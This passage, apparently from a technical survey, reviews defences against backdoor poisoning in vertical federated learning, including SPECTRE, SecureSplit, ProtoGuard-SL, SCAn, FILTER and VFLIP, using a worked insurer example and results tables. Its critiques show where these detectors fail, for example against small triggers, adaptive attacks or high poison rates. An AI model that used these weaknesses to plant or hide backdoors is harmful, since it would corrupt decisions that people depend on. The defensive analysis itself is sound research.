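The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. Their experiments seem not to meet the condition, yet the method still worked. The means and singular values they report for two attacks imply a shift of at most about six times $\sigma$, while the condition would require at least eight. In their main experiments, one round of removal left at most seven of the 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. When they added 250, it left between 0 and 57.

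### When random variation hides the trigger

The 512-dimension example shows what the method can do with a shift of 4, far below the guarantee. Every clean direction has a variance of 1. If 1% of customers carry the trigger, the variance along its direction rises to

$$1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 4^2 \approx 1.16.$$

With unlimited data, this would be the direction of greatest variance. In a finite set, some directions show more variance than others by chance, and the insurer has 512 dimensions in which that can happen. According to a standard result in random-matrix theory, the direction of greatest variance in a large set of $n$ samples with $d$ coordinates reveals the trigger only if the trigger's extra variance exceeds about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

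The table applies that rule to three sets of embeddings. The last column shows roughly how many poisoned customers the insurer would remove by following the one-and-a-half-times rule.

| Embeddings examined | Poisoned | Extra variance | Needed | Poisoned customers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 5,000, all classes | 50 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1 of 50 |
| All 50,000 | 500 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 315 of 500 |
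| The attacked class, 5,000 | 500 | 1.44 | 0.32 | 460 of 500 |

In the single batch, the direction of greatest variance is mostly noise, so using it to choose which customers to remove works about as well as choosing at random. With all 50,000 customers the trigger becomes detectable, but the estimated direction still differs noticeably from the true one, and the insurer removes about 435 clean customers along with the 315 poisoned ones.

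Sorting by class makes the test much more effective. The third row has the same 500 poisoned customers as the second, but they now make up 10% of the set. The insurer again removes 750 customers, and this time about 460 of them are poisoned. It does not know which class is under attack, so it has to repeat the test for all ten classes.

The test is harder to apply to real embeddings because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose low-risk customers differ widely in how much they exercise, which gives one clean direction a variance of 25. The variance along the trigger is only 2.44, even in the attacked class. The direction with the most variance then reflects exercise, so the insurer removes the most and least active customers. More data doesn't fix this, because it reduces random noise but not real differences between customers.

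The images that Tran and colleagues studied were better suited to this kind of test. For one class, the three largest singular values, which measure the spread along the widest directions, were 1,194, 1,116 and 968 before poisoning, so no single direction dominated the clean data. Poisoning raised the largest value to 1,613.

### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the poison's signal often lies in directions where the clean data vary little. They therefore whiten the data, rescaling it so that the clean samples have the same variance in every direction. In the example, whitening reduces the variance in the exercise direction from 25 to 1 and leaves the variance in the trigger direction at 2.44, which is now the largest.

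The insurer needs the covariance of the clean embeddings for this, but it has only the mixture. Whitening with the covariance of the mixture would shrink the variance along the trigger direction to 1 as well and erase the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of bad samples can distort only slightly. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes the simplest method of this type, for estimating a mean. The method finds the direction of greatest variance, discards the samples that lie unusually far along it, and repeats until the variance is not too large in any direction.

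A robust covariance estimate needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ samples. With $d = 512$ coordinates and a poison rate of $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 26 million, ignoring constants, but the insurer has only 5,000 customers in the class. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the data to the $k$ directions with the largest variance. If $k$ is too small, this may drop the trigger's direction, and if $k$ is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. Hayase and colleagues try many values and keep the one that gives the highest average suspicion score after whitening. In the worst of their test cases, this still removed 87% of the poison, while a fixed $k$ of 20 removed none and a fixed $k$ of 100 removed 4%.

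The final step scores each whitened sample $\tilde{h}_i$ by

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^\top Q\, \tilde{h}_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened samples and $\mathrm{Tr}(Q)$ is the sum of $Q$'s diagonal. With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the squared norm divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the widest direction. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives the widest direction $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a direction whose variance is still 1. This compromise helps when the poison occupies several directions, as it does if the trigger varies between samples.

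The robust covariance estimate makes a large difference. Against one attack with a varying trigger and 250 poisoned images, the procedure caught none without whitening, 119 with the ordinary covariance and 245 with the robust estimate.

Most of the attacks they tested mislabel the poisoned images, which a VFL client cannot do. Their "label-consistent" attack is the closest match to VFL, because its poisoned images really belong to the target class. The table gives the number of poisoned images that each defence removed in one version of this attack. The target class had 5,000 clean images, and "PCA" is the method of Tran and colleagues.

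| Poisoned images | PCA | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| 62 | 0 | 5 | 62 |

Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster the clustering baseline should take samples from, but it still missed most of the poisoned samples. SPECTRE caught all of them, even when they made up about 1.2% of the class.

SPECTRE has had mixed results elsewhere. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on attacks that poison the small synthetic data sets people use in place of large ones. It separated the poisoned samples well in some cases, such as one on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image set. SPECTRE also needs an estimate of the poison rate, and it removes a fixed number of samples even if no attack has taken place.

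An insurer using these methods would have to choose which layer to test. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak in the raw images, and argue that training amplifies it because the trigger predicts the label so well. An attacker who adds a trigger directly to the embedding skips the bottom model, so any amplification would have to happen in the top model. The insurer owns the top model and can inspect its hidden layers, but by the time the signal is clear there, the top model has probably learned the backdoor. Retraining to remove it would require every client to cooperate, including the attacker.

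### SecureSplit

SecureSplit, the defence that Dou and colleagues designed for split networks, avoids this problem by filtering embeddings in every training round. It does not use labels. The server processes the joint embeddings of a batch as follows.

1. It reduces them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that draws a map of the data on which samples that were close neighbours stay close.
2. It expands the two coordinates back to the original number of dimensions with a polynomial kernel, which forms products and powers of them.
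3. It takes the coordinate-wise median $\Lambda$ of the expanded embeddings.
4. It finds the smallest radius $R$ around $\Lambda$ that contains at least half of them.
5. It enlarges the radius to spare more clean samples, and trains only on the embeddings inside.

The enlarged radius is

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the variance of the expanded embeddings and $\alpha = 1.5$. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius grows by a factor of $1 + 1/2 = 1.5$. If $\sigma = 8.5$, it grows by $1 + 1/10 = 1.1$. Dou and colleagues expect poison to increase the variance, so a high variance calls for a tighter filter.

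The rule is flawed because variance depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every expanded embedding by ten would not change the geometry, but it would raise a variance of 0.5 to 50 and cut the enlargement from 50% to about 2%.

In the four-client experiments, each client held a separate part of every image, and the poison rate was 1%. Training lasted 120 rounds, and the poisoning began at round 80. One baseline was HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense regions without a preset number of clusters. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10.

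| Attack | No defence | HDBSCAN | SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Fu | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| He and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

SecureSplit did about as well on the other three data sets, and its ordinary accuracy usually matched or slightly exceeded that of the undefended model. It also kept the ASR at 0.08 against an attack that Dou and colleagues tuned to stay inside the radius.

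HDBSCAN's failure against the last attack in the table is surprising, since that attack sends the same vector for every poisoned sample. It probably fails because it received joint embeddings, which also include vectors from three honest clients that differ from sample to sample. If the server searched each client's embeddings separately for exact duplicates, it would find this attack immediately, though an attacker could evade that search by adding a little noise.

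The ablation suggests that most of SecureSplit's success comes from reshaping the embeddings. The plain distance test described earlier applied the same filter to raw embeddings, and it left the ASR under VILLAIN above 0.6. When Dou and colleagues kept the reshaping but replaced the filter with k-means, the ASR was 0.19.

### One ball around ten classes

The reason the reshaping works is less clear. The filter relies on clean embeddings surrounding a single centre, but a network trained to distinguish ten classes tends to produce ten groups of embeddings, which UMAP usually shows as separate clusters.

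Suppose the ten class clusters lie in a row at positions 1 to 10, with equal numbers of customers in each. The median is 5.5, and a radius of about 2.5 covers half of the customers. Multiplying the radius by 1.1 gives 2.75, which excludes four whole classes. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives 3.75, which still excludes two. A poisoned group near the middle of the row passes the filter in both cases.

The filter cannot have removed the same two classes throughout training, because a model that never saw two of the ten classes could not classify more than 80% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and SecureSplit reached 85%. UMAP's maps depend partly on chance, so different classes may have landed on the outside in different rounds, and the model may have seen each of them often enough to learn it. But poisoned embeddings would then land in the middle in some rounds too. Dou and colleagues report only accuracy and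 ASR, not how many clean and poisoned embeddings the filter removed or from which classes, so their results do not show whether this happened.

UMAP is also an odd choice for a filter that measures distance from a global centre. It preserves neighbourhoods, as Dou and colleagues stress, but the distances between far-apart groups on its maps are unreliable. A compact group of poisoned samples may well form a separate cluster, but that cluster will not necessarily be far from the median.

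The poisoned samples also have to be one another's neighbours. In the 512-dimension example, the squared distance between two triggered embeddings averages 1,024, because the trigger cancels out. Between a triggered and a clean embedding it averages 1,040. That difference of 16 has little effect on which samples are nearest, because the squared distances from any one customer to the others have a standard deviation of about 55. UMAP commonly looks at each sample's 15 nearest neighbours. In a batch of 5,000 with 50 poisoned customers, a triggered customer's 15 neighbours would include about 0.3 other triggered customers on average, compared with 0.15 by chance. With a shift of 12 instead of 4, about 12 of the 15 would be triggered, but the norm test can already detect a shift of that size.

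The polynomial expansion cannot restore information that UMAP has lost, although Dou and colleagues describe it as doing so, because every expanded coordinate is a function of the same two numbers. As evidence, they report that the expansion raises a "separation ratio", the average distance between clean and poisoned embeddings divided by the average distance between clean ones. Stretching large distances more than small ones is enough to raise this ratio. For example, squaring distances of 2 and 3 raises their ratio from 1.5 to 2.25, but their order stays the same and a threshold would separate them no better.

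Dou and colleagues also tried replacing UMAP with principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions of greatest variance. This version lowered the ASR to 0.25 under VILLAIN and to 0.03 under BadVFL, even though poison tends to lie in other directions, according to Hayase and colleagues. The triggers in these experiments may therefore have been large enough to dominate the variance of the embeddings, in which case simpler tests could have found them too. The seven defences used for comparison do not include activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE, all of which examine one class at a time.

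## Tests within each class, using the labels

The insurer can examine one class at a time because it has a label for every past customer. Most attackers in VFL have to put their trigger on customers from a single class, so sorting the embeddings by label puts the poisoned ones in the same class. Several newer defences rely on this and differ mainly in how they decide whether a class contains one group of customers or two.

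### How a rare trigger becomes common in one class

With ten equal classes, the poison rate within the target class is ten times the rate over all samples. The table applies this to the 512-dimension example, where the trigger shifts an embedding by 4 and clean embeddings have a variance of 1 in every direction. The last column assumes that the whole shift falls on one coordinate.

| Poisoned, of all samples | Poisoned, of the target class | Variance along the trigger | Shift in the class median |
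|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2.44 | 0.14 |
| 3% | 30% | 4.36 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 50% | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.00 | 4.00 |

At 1% poisoning, the variance along the trigger direction is high enough for a spectral test, and the median hardly moves, so it still describes a typical clean customer.

At 5%, the two groups are easy to see, but the insurer can't tell which one is poisoned. The median lies halfway between them, and one more poisoned customer would pull it towards the poisoned group. At 10%, every low-risk customer carries the trigger, so nobody in the class stands out.

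These figures depend on the number and size of the classes. With two classes of equal size, a rate of 5% over all samples is only 10% of the target class.

Labels do not help every measurement, and they added little to BVBench's size score.

### Similarity to every class

*ProtoGuard-SL*, a defence from April 2026, compares each embedding with all the classes and then checks whether the resulting pattern is normal for the embedding's own class. It works on joint embeddings in four steps.

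1. For each class $c$, the server computes a prototype $p_c$, the coordinate-wise median of the embeddings labelled $c$.
2. It describes each embedding $E_k$ by its cosine similarity to every prototype, $v_k = [\cos(E_k, p_1), \dots, \cos(E_k, p_C)]$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.
3. It takes the median $\mu_c$ of these descriptions within each class, and gives each embedding the deviation score $s_k = \|v_k - \mu_{y_k}\|_2$, where $y_k$ is its label.
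4. It ranks the scores within each class and discards the embeddings that deviate most.

Suppose the insurer has three risk bands, and a typical low-risk customer has similarities of $(0.9, 0.4, 0.1)$ to the low, medium and high prototypes. A customer with $(0.88, 0.43, 0.12)$ gets a score of 0.04. Another customer, whose embedding carries a trigger, has $(0.70, 0.35, 0.40)$ and gets a score of 0.36.

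The last step uses conformal filtering, which judges a score only by its rank and so needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Each embedding gets the p-value

$$p_k = \frac{|\{s \in S_c : s \ge s_k\}| + 1}{|S_c| + 1},$$

where $S_c$ is the set of scores in its class. The server keeps the embedding if $p_k$ exceeds a significance level $\alpha$. If the low-risk band has 99 customers and the triggered one has the third-highest score, three scores are at least as high as its own, so its p-value is $(3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04$. If the other customer's score ranks 70th, its p-value is 0.71. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the server discards the first and keeps the second.

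The experiments used four clients, one of them malicious, and the poisoning began in round 20 of 80. The table shows ordinary accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR), both on CIFAR-10. VFLIP, by Cho and colleagues, was the strongest of the four baseline defences.

| Attack | No defence | VFLIP | ProtoGuard-SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 0.80 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.83 / 0.06 |
| He and colleagues | 0.77 / 0.95 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.85 / 0.05 |
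| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.28 | 0.84 / 0.03 |

On SVHN and a table of bank customers, the ASR was between 0.04 and 0.08.

BadVFL is a natural target for this method because the similarity vector measures the mismatch that the attack creates between label and embedding.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 removed one component at a time.

| Version | VILLAIN | He and colleagues | BadVFL |
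|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Without the similarity vector | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Without the comparison to all classes | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Without class-by-class treatment | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The similarity vector matters most, because it reduces a joint embedding of hundreds or thousands of coordinates to ten numbers. This removes a lot of random variation but may also remove the trigger. Ten prototypes span at most ten dimensions, so if a shift of length 4 pointed in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the part within their span would have a length of only about 0.56. The method presumably works because the triggers in these experiments did not point in random directions. VILLAIN, for instance, shifts the dimensions in which embeddings vary most, which are likely the ones that separate the classes.

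The accuracy figures warrant some caution because the defended model reached 83% to 85% on CIFAR-10 even though the clients used fully connected networks, which are usually weak on images. Zhao and colleagues got 76% with two parties and no attack. The paper also doesn't compare its defence with SecureSplit, although the two papers share an author and have similar set-ups.

### Discarding half of every class

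Conformal methods normally rank a new observation against a reference set that is known to be clean. The significance level is then the false positive rate the user will accept, typically 0.05 or 0.01. ProtoGuard-SL ranks each class against itself, and its default $\alpha$ is 0.5. In the band of 99 customers, this removes the 49 with the highest scores, and it would remove 49 even if the whole band were clean.

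With 50,000 past customers, the insurer would train on about 25,000 whether or not anyone had attacked. The discarded half would contain the least typical members of each class, such as healthy people with an unusual medical history, whom an insurer particularly needs its model to learn from. The paper describes 0.5 as the best balance between accuracy and protection, and does not discuss the lost half. Its defended models are more accurate on average than the undefended ones in most tests, but the average could hide worse predictions for unusual customers.

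The high setting seems necessary. At an $\alpha$ of 0.3, the ASR was 0.68 under VILLAIN, 0.69 under the attack by He and colleagues and 0.46 under BadVFL. The ASR was as low at 0.7 as at 0.5. At 0.9, when the server keeps only a tenth of each class, accuracy fell to between 0.52 and 0.57.

The p-value formula may explain this. The server ranks poisoned embeddings against a set that includes them, so if they make up a share $q$ of the class and have the highest scores, their p-values go up to $q$. The server must set $\alpha$ to at least $q$ to remove them all, but it does not know $q$.

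The default poison rate in these experiments was 5%. The paper does not say whether that is a share of all samples or of the target class, and neither reading fits the results well.

- If it is a share of all samples, half of the target class on CIFAR-10 is poisoned. An $\alpha$ of 0.3 would then leave at least two fifths of the poison in place, which agrees with the high ASR. But the medians would be at their breaking point, and the good result at 0.5 would depend on the attacker falling slightly short of half.
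- If it is a share of the target class, the medians are safe. But an $\alpha$ of 0.3 removes six times as many samples from that class as the attacker poisoned. For the attack to survive that, many poisoned embeddings must have looked more typical than a large part of the clean ones, so the score would not separate the two groups well.

The paper analyses other poison rates only in a supplement. It includes no adaptive attacks, although it criticises earlier defences for protecting too little against them. An attacker who knew the method would try to keep the ten similarities normal, and none of the three attacks was designed to do that.

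### One group or two

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) did include adaptive attacks when they evaluated an earlier class-wise test, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), in *Demon in the Variant*. They designed it for ordinary image classifiers after finding that activation clustering fails against triggers that work only on images from one class. With such a trigger, the model has to take the rest of the image into account as well as the trigger, so the hidden-layer vectors of poisoned and clean images overlap.

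SCAn assumes that the vector $r$ of an image is the sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the same for all members of class $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is individual variation. In face recognition, $\mu_t$ would represent the person and $\varepsilon$ the pose, lighting and expression. The key assumption is that $\varepsilon$ has the same covariance $S_\varepsilon$ in every class, because people smile and turn their heads in much the same ways. The server can therefore learn from the other classes what normal variation looks like, and use that to judge a class that may be poisoned.

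For each class, SCAn finds the best division into two groups with separate centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. It then measures how much better two centres fit than one:

$$J_t = \sum_r \left[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_j)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\right],$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that contains $r$. The factor $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ has the same effect as the whitening in SPECTRE.

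If six customers have one coordinate each, with values $-1, 0, 0, 1, 5, 5$ and a normal variance of 1, the squared distances to a single centre add up to 35.3. With one centre at 0 and another at 5, they add up to 2, so $J = 33.3$. A clean class with values $-1, -1, 0, 0, 1, 1$ also fits better with two centres, but its $J$ is only 3.

Since every class improves to some extent, SCAn compares the classes with one another. It divides the distance of each class's $J$ from the median $J$ by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. If the result is above $e^2 \approx 7.39$, SCAn marks the class as poisoned. For example, if the median $J$ is 3 and the median distance is 0.5, a class with $J = 33.3$ scores about 41.

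Tang and colleagues tested this on 1,376 poisoned models that classify traffic signs into 43 classes. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the attacked classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes under the class-specific attack, while activation clustering flagged 77.5%. Neither method flagged any clean classes when the attack used ordinary triggers.

SCAn estimates $S_\varepsilon$ from a small set of clean data, which Zhao and colleagues say a realistic VFL server does not have. However, SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of that set were contaminated. With ten equal classes, a poison rate of 1% over all samples contaminates at most 10% of any class, so the insurer might be able to use its ordinary training embeddings instead. It could not do so at a rate of 5%, which could contaminate half of one class.

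Because SCAn compares classes with each other, it can never raise an alarm if the insurer has only two, "accept" and "reject". The two values of $J$ are then equally far from their median, so both classes score $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$ whatever the attacker does. SCAn is also less reliable when an attacker targets many classes at once. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it began to miss attacked classes once there were eight or more triggers.

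In one adaptive test, an automated search adjusted the trigger to lower SCAn's score. After 10,000 attempts, which took a month on two graphics processors, the score had not fallen meaningfully. In another test, Tang and colleagues trained 100 models on identical data and found that the estimates of $S_\varepsilon$ differed from each other by about as much as their own size, so an attacker could not learn the target model's covariance from a copy. This argument is weaker in VFL, where the attacker runs one of the bottom models and can observe how its own embeddings vary. It would still hold to some extent if the insurer applied SCAn to a hidden layer of its top model, which no client sees.

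### Trying out a suspected trigger

Finding two groups does not show that one of them is poisoned, and the retraining check from activation clustering is unreliable in VFL. *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the difference between the groups behaves like a trigger. After training, the server does the following for each class.

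1. It keeps the training samples that the model assigns to their labelled class.
2. It divides their joint embeddings into two clusters with k-means, and treats the smaller cluster as suspect.
3. It subtracts the average clean embedding of that class from the average of the suspect cluster. The result is a candidate trigger.
4. It adds the candidate to clean embeddings from all other classes, and counts how many the model now assigns to this class.

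The class with the highest count is the presumed target. For example, if adding the candidate from the low-risk band makes the model classify 95% of clean high-risk customers as low-risk, the insurer has good evidence of a backdoor. An ordinary difference between two kinds of low-risk customer should have a weaker effect, though it could still move some customers across the boundary.

The server then fine-tunes the top model so that adding the candidate no longer changes the prediction. This doesn't require the clients to cooperate. Both stages need clean validation data, and Chen, Xiang and colleagues set aside 5% of the training set for this. The table gives their results for VILLAIN with two parties. The last two columns show how well the clustering identified individual poisoned samples.

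| Data set | ASR before | ASR after | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.82% | 1.35% | 100% | 0% |
| NUS-WIDE (images with text) | 99.99% | 2.22% | 100% | 0% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.93% | 5.74% | 53.10% | 44.49% |
| ImageNette | 99.98% | 0.00% | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on CINIC-10 and by about one point or less on the others.

On CINIC-10 the clustering was hardly better than chance, yet the ASR fell below 6%. If the suspect cluster contains 53% of the poisoned samples and 44% of the clean ones, its average contains little information about the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data may therefore have removed much of the backdoor by itself. Chen, Xiang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning without the candidate trigger, so it is unclear how much the detection step contributed. Zhao and colleagues found that the defence barely changed the ASR on most of their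 data sets.

The method also assumes that the poisoned cluster is the smaller one, which fails once the attacker has poisoned half of the class. The poison rate was 5% for VILLAIN and up to 10% in a further test on CINIC-10. With ten equal classes, 10% of all samples would be the entire target class, so these rates are probably shares of that class. If so, the tests stayed well below the 50% at which the assumption fails.

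### Learning the backdoor first

*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) lets the attack succeed for most of the training, then uses the infected model to find the poisoned data. It applies two filters to each batch, starting at epoch 85 of 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data).

The first filter detects near-duplicates. For each client and label, the server groups embeddings within a distance of 0.001 of one another and assigns random labels to the members of the largest group. In the 512-dimension example, two clean embeddings are typically about 32 apart, so a group this tight is very unlikely to occur naturally. The filter targets fixed-vector attacks like the one by He and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it reduced that attack's success rate from 85% to 0.2%, even though the attacker added noise to the vector. When the filter required exact duplicates, the rate was 95%. The filter did little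 against the other attacks.

The second filter uses the labels through the loss. A model with a backdoor is unusually confident about poisoned samples, so their loss is very low. The server starts a second top model from scratch and trains it on the 15% of each batch with the highest loss, which should contain little poison. It then compares the two models on every sample:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{old}}}{|L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}|}.$$

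If a poisoned sample has a loss of 0.01 under the old model and 3 under the new one, its score is about 0.003. A clean sample with losses of 0.2 and 0.5 scores much higher. The server trains the new model on the highest-scoring samples, whose share of the batch grows to 90% by the end of training. In the last epochs, it also trains the new model on the lowest-scoring 10% with shuffled labels, to break any link between the trigger and the target class. After training, the server uses the new model to make predictions.

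The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with two clients and a poison rate of 3%. The fixed mask overwrites only some coordinates of an embedding with set values.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, FILTER | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FILTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 91.0% | 10.5% | 72.3% | 70.7% |
| He and colleagues | 94.0% | 0.2% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 73.1% | 23.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
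| Fixed mask | 88.7% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 71.4% |

Without the final label-shuffling step, the ASR under VILLAIN was 55%, so the filters alone missed many poisoned samples. One likely reason is that the poisoned samples have correct labels. A clean model can therefore also classify them correctly from the other client's embedding, so the gap between the two losses may be small.

Shuffling also affects clean samples. In a batch of 256 with 3% poison, about eight samples are poisoned, but the server shuffles the labels of about 26. Even if the scores rank every sample perfectly, about 18 of those are clean. Hu and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the new model was already getting most of these samples wrong. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only one to three points.

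FILTER's results on a table of bank customers may be weaker than they look. FILTER reduced the ASR to zero against all four attacks, with an accuracy of 88.1% or 88.2%, but nearly 89% of the customers belong to one class. A model that put every customer in that class would have about the same accuracy, and an ASR of zero if the target was the other class. Three of the four rival defences also have an accuracy of exactly 88.1% in some tests.

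The defence's fixed starting point was not easy to exploit. The ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed low when the attacker began at epoch 90, after the defence had started, or stopped at epoch 97, before the last step. However, these attackers changed only their timing and did not try to give poisoned samples a normal loss.

### Why these tests belong to training

The insurer has no label for a new applicant, so it can't calculate a loss or choose which class to measure a deviation from. UBD (Universal Backdoor Defense) and FILTER avoid this problem by repairing or replacing the top model before anyone uses it, and ProtoGuard-SL avoids it by keeping poison out of the training data. None of them would find evidence of Liu and colleagues' triggerless attack in the training embeddings, because the attacker behaves honestly until prediction.

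The insurer could use the predicted class in place of the label. For a triggered applicant, that is the target class, so the insurer would test whether the applicant looks like a normal low-risk customer. This test is sensible if the stored low-risk embeddings are clean. But if 10% of them carry the trigger and have the highest deviation scores, a triggered applicant will rank among that 10% and get a p-value anywhere up to 0.1. A threshold of 0.01 would catch only about one in ten triggered applicants. ProtoGuard-SL's default of 0.5 would catch them all, but it would also reject nearly half of the genuine applicants.

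SCAn has a similar test for use during prediction. It adds each new image to the class the model predicts, divides that class into two groups again, and raises an alarm if the class looks poisoned and the image falls in the group with fewer known clean members. On traffic signs, it detected 95% of triggered images with a false positive rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable. The insurer could therefore receive about 50 fraudulent applications before the test is reliable, unless its stored training embeddings already contain enough examples of the trigger.

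## Tests that compare one party's embedding with the others'

A new applicant has no label, but the clinic's embedding, which the wearable maker doesn't control, gives the insurer some evidence of the true class. If the clinic's embedding is typical of someone seriously ill and the wearable maker's is typical of someone in excellent health, one of them may be false, even if neither looks unusual by itself.

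### The argument and its premises

VFLIP, the defence by Cho and colleagues, rests on an argument with four premises.

1. All parties describe the same person, so their embeddings are correlated.
2. During training, the trigger appears only beside other parties' embeddings of target-class members.
3. At prediction, the trigger appears beside embeddings of someone from another class.
4. The server can measure the resulting mismatch.

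We can expect the clinic's embedding and the wearable embedding to be correlated, both because people who are ill tend to move less and because training adjusts both bottom models to the same labels. Even if activity and health were unrelated within each risk band, the clinic's embedding would still help the insurer guess the band, and therefore the average wearable embedding in that band, but not how this customer differs from that average.

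The 512-dimension example shows how strong the correlation has to be. Suppose the insurer can use the clinic's embedding to predict a share $s$ of the variance in the wearable maker's embedding, equally in every direction. The prediction error then has variance $1-s$ in each direction, so its squared length averages $512(1-s)$. A trigger of length 4 adds 16 to this average.

| Share of variance predicted | Average squared error, clean | Triggered embeddings caught at 1% FPR |
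|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 256 | 9% |
| 75% | 128 | 35% |
| 90% | 51 | 98% |

With no correlation, the insurer would predict the same average vector for everyone, and the comparison would be no better than the distance test. Predicting half of the variance would make the comparison only slightly better than that test.

Triggers that replace the whole embedding, such as the fixed vector of He and colleagues, are much easier to catch because they leave none of the customer's data to match against the clinic's record. If such a vector is as long as an ordinary embedding, the insurer could catch about 99% of cases even if it could predict only a tenth of the variance.

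These tests need the parties' embeddings to be correlated, which conflicts with the reason for using VFL. The insurer wants the wearable maker's data because they contain information that the clinic lacks. The more of this information they contain, the less the clinic's embedding can help check whether the wearable maker's is genuine. Image benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by giving each party a piece of the same picture, a split that Zhao and colleagues call artificial.

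The server has to learn what is normal from training embeddings that may already be poisoned, so detection depends on which partner embeddings the trigger appeared beside during training. If only low-risk customers carried the trigger, the server can learn to accept it beside a healthy clinic record but not beside a serious diagnosis. In the BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues, triggered embeddings already appear beside source-class partners during training, and with enough such samples the server could learn that this is normal. In the *ProtoGuard-SL* experiments, however, VFLIP did slightly better against this attack than against the other two. The triggerless attack leaves the training embeddings clean, so the server could learn normal combinations from them and might then detect the manipulated embedding at prediction.

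These tests also work only if the other parties' embeddings contain information about the true class. If the wearable data alone are enough to make most predictions, the clinic's embeddings of high-risk and low-risk applicants will look much the same. Genuine applicants can also have mismatched embeddings. A marathon runner with newly diagnosed heart disease would, and the insurer particularly needs both embeddings to judge that person correctly.

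### CoPur

An earlier method, *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), tries to recover the true joint embedding directly. The paper studies sensors, such as those in a phone and a watch, that send embeddings to a central computer. A single organisation owns all the sensors and protects them during training, so an attacker can corrupt them only during prediction. The central computer trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on clean joint embeddings. Ideally, the autoencoder reproduces only inputs that resemble its training data.

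At prediction, the computer receives a joint embedding $h$ in which some parts may be false. It searches for a joint embedding $l$ that the autoencoder reproduces and that is as close as possible to $h$, with the distance measured separately for each of the $N$ parties:

$$\min_l \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|h_i - l_i\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(E(l)) = l,$$

where $E$ compresses and $D$ reconstructs. Ideally, the computer would change as few parties' embeddings as possible, but that problem is too hard to solve efficiently, so it minimises the total distance instead.

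Suppose three honest parties would always send the same number, so that every valid joint embedding has the form $(x, x, x)$. The server receives $(2, 2, 9)$. Setting $x = 2$ gives a total distance of 7, and any other value gives more, so the method recovers 2. It would also recover 2 if the third party had sent 9,000. A simpler defence called manifold projection picks the valid vector nearest to the whole joint embedding in Euclidean distance. Here that gives the mean, 4.33, which the attacker can move as far as it likes by changing the number it sends.

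With two parties, the server might receive $(2, 9)$. Every $x$ from 2 to 9 has a total distance of 7 from the two values. The gap between them shows that something is wrong, but not which party is responsible.

Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true embedding exactly under the following condition. Take any two valid joint embeddings, and let $v$ be the difference between them. For every possible set of $q$ corrupted parties, with $q$ less than half of the total, the condition is

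$$\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|v_i\|_2 > \sum_{i\ \text{corrupted}} \|v_i\|_2.$$

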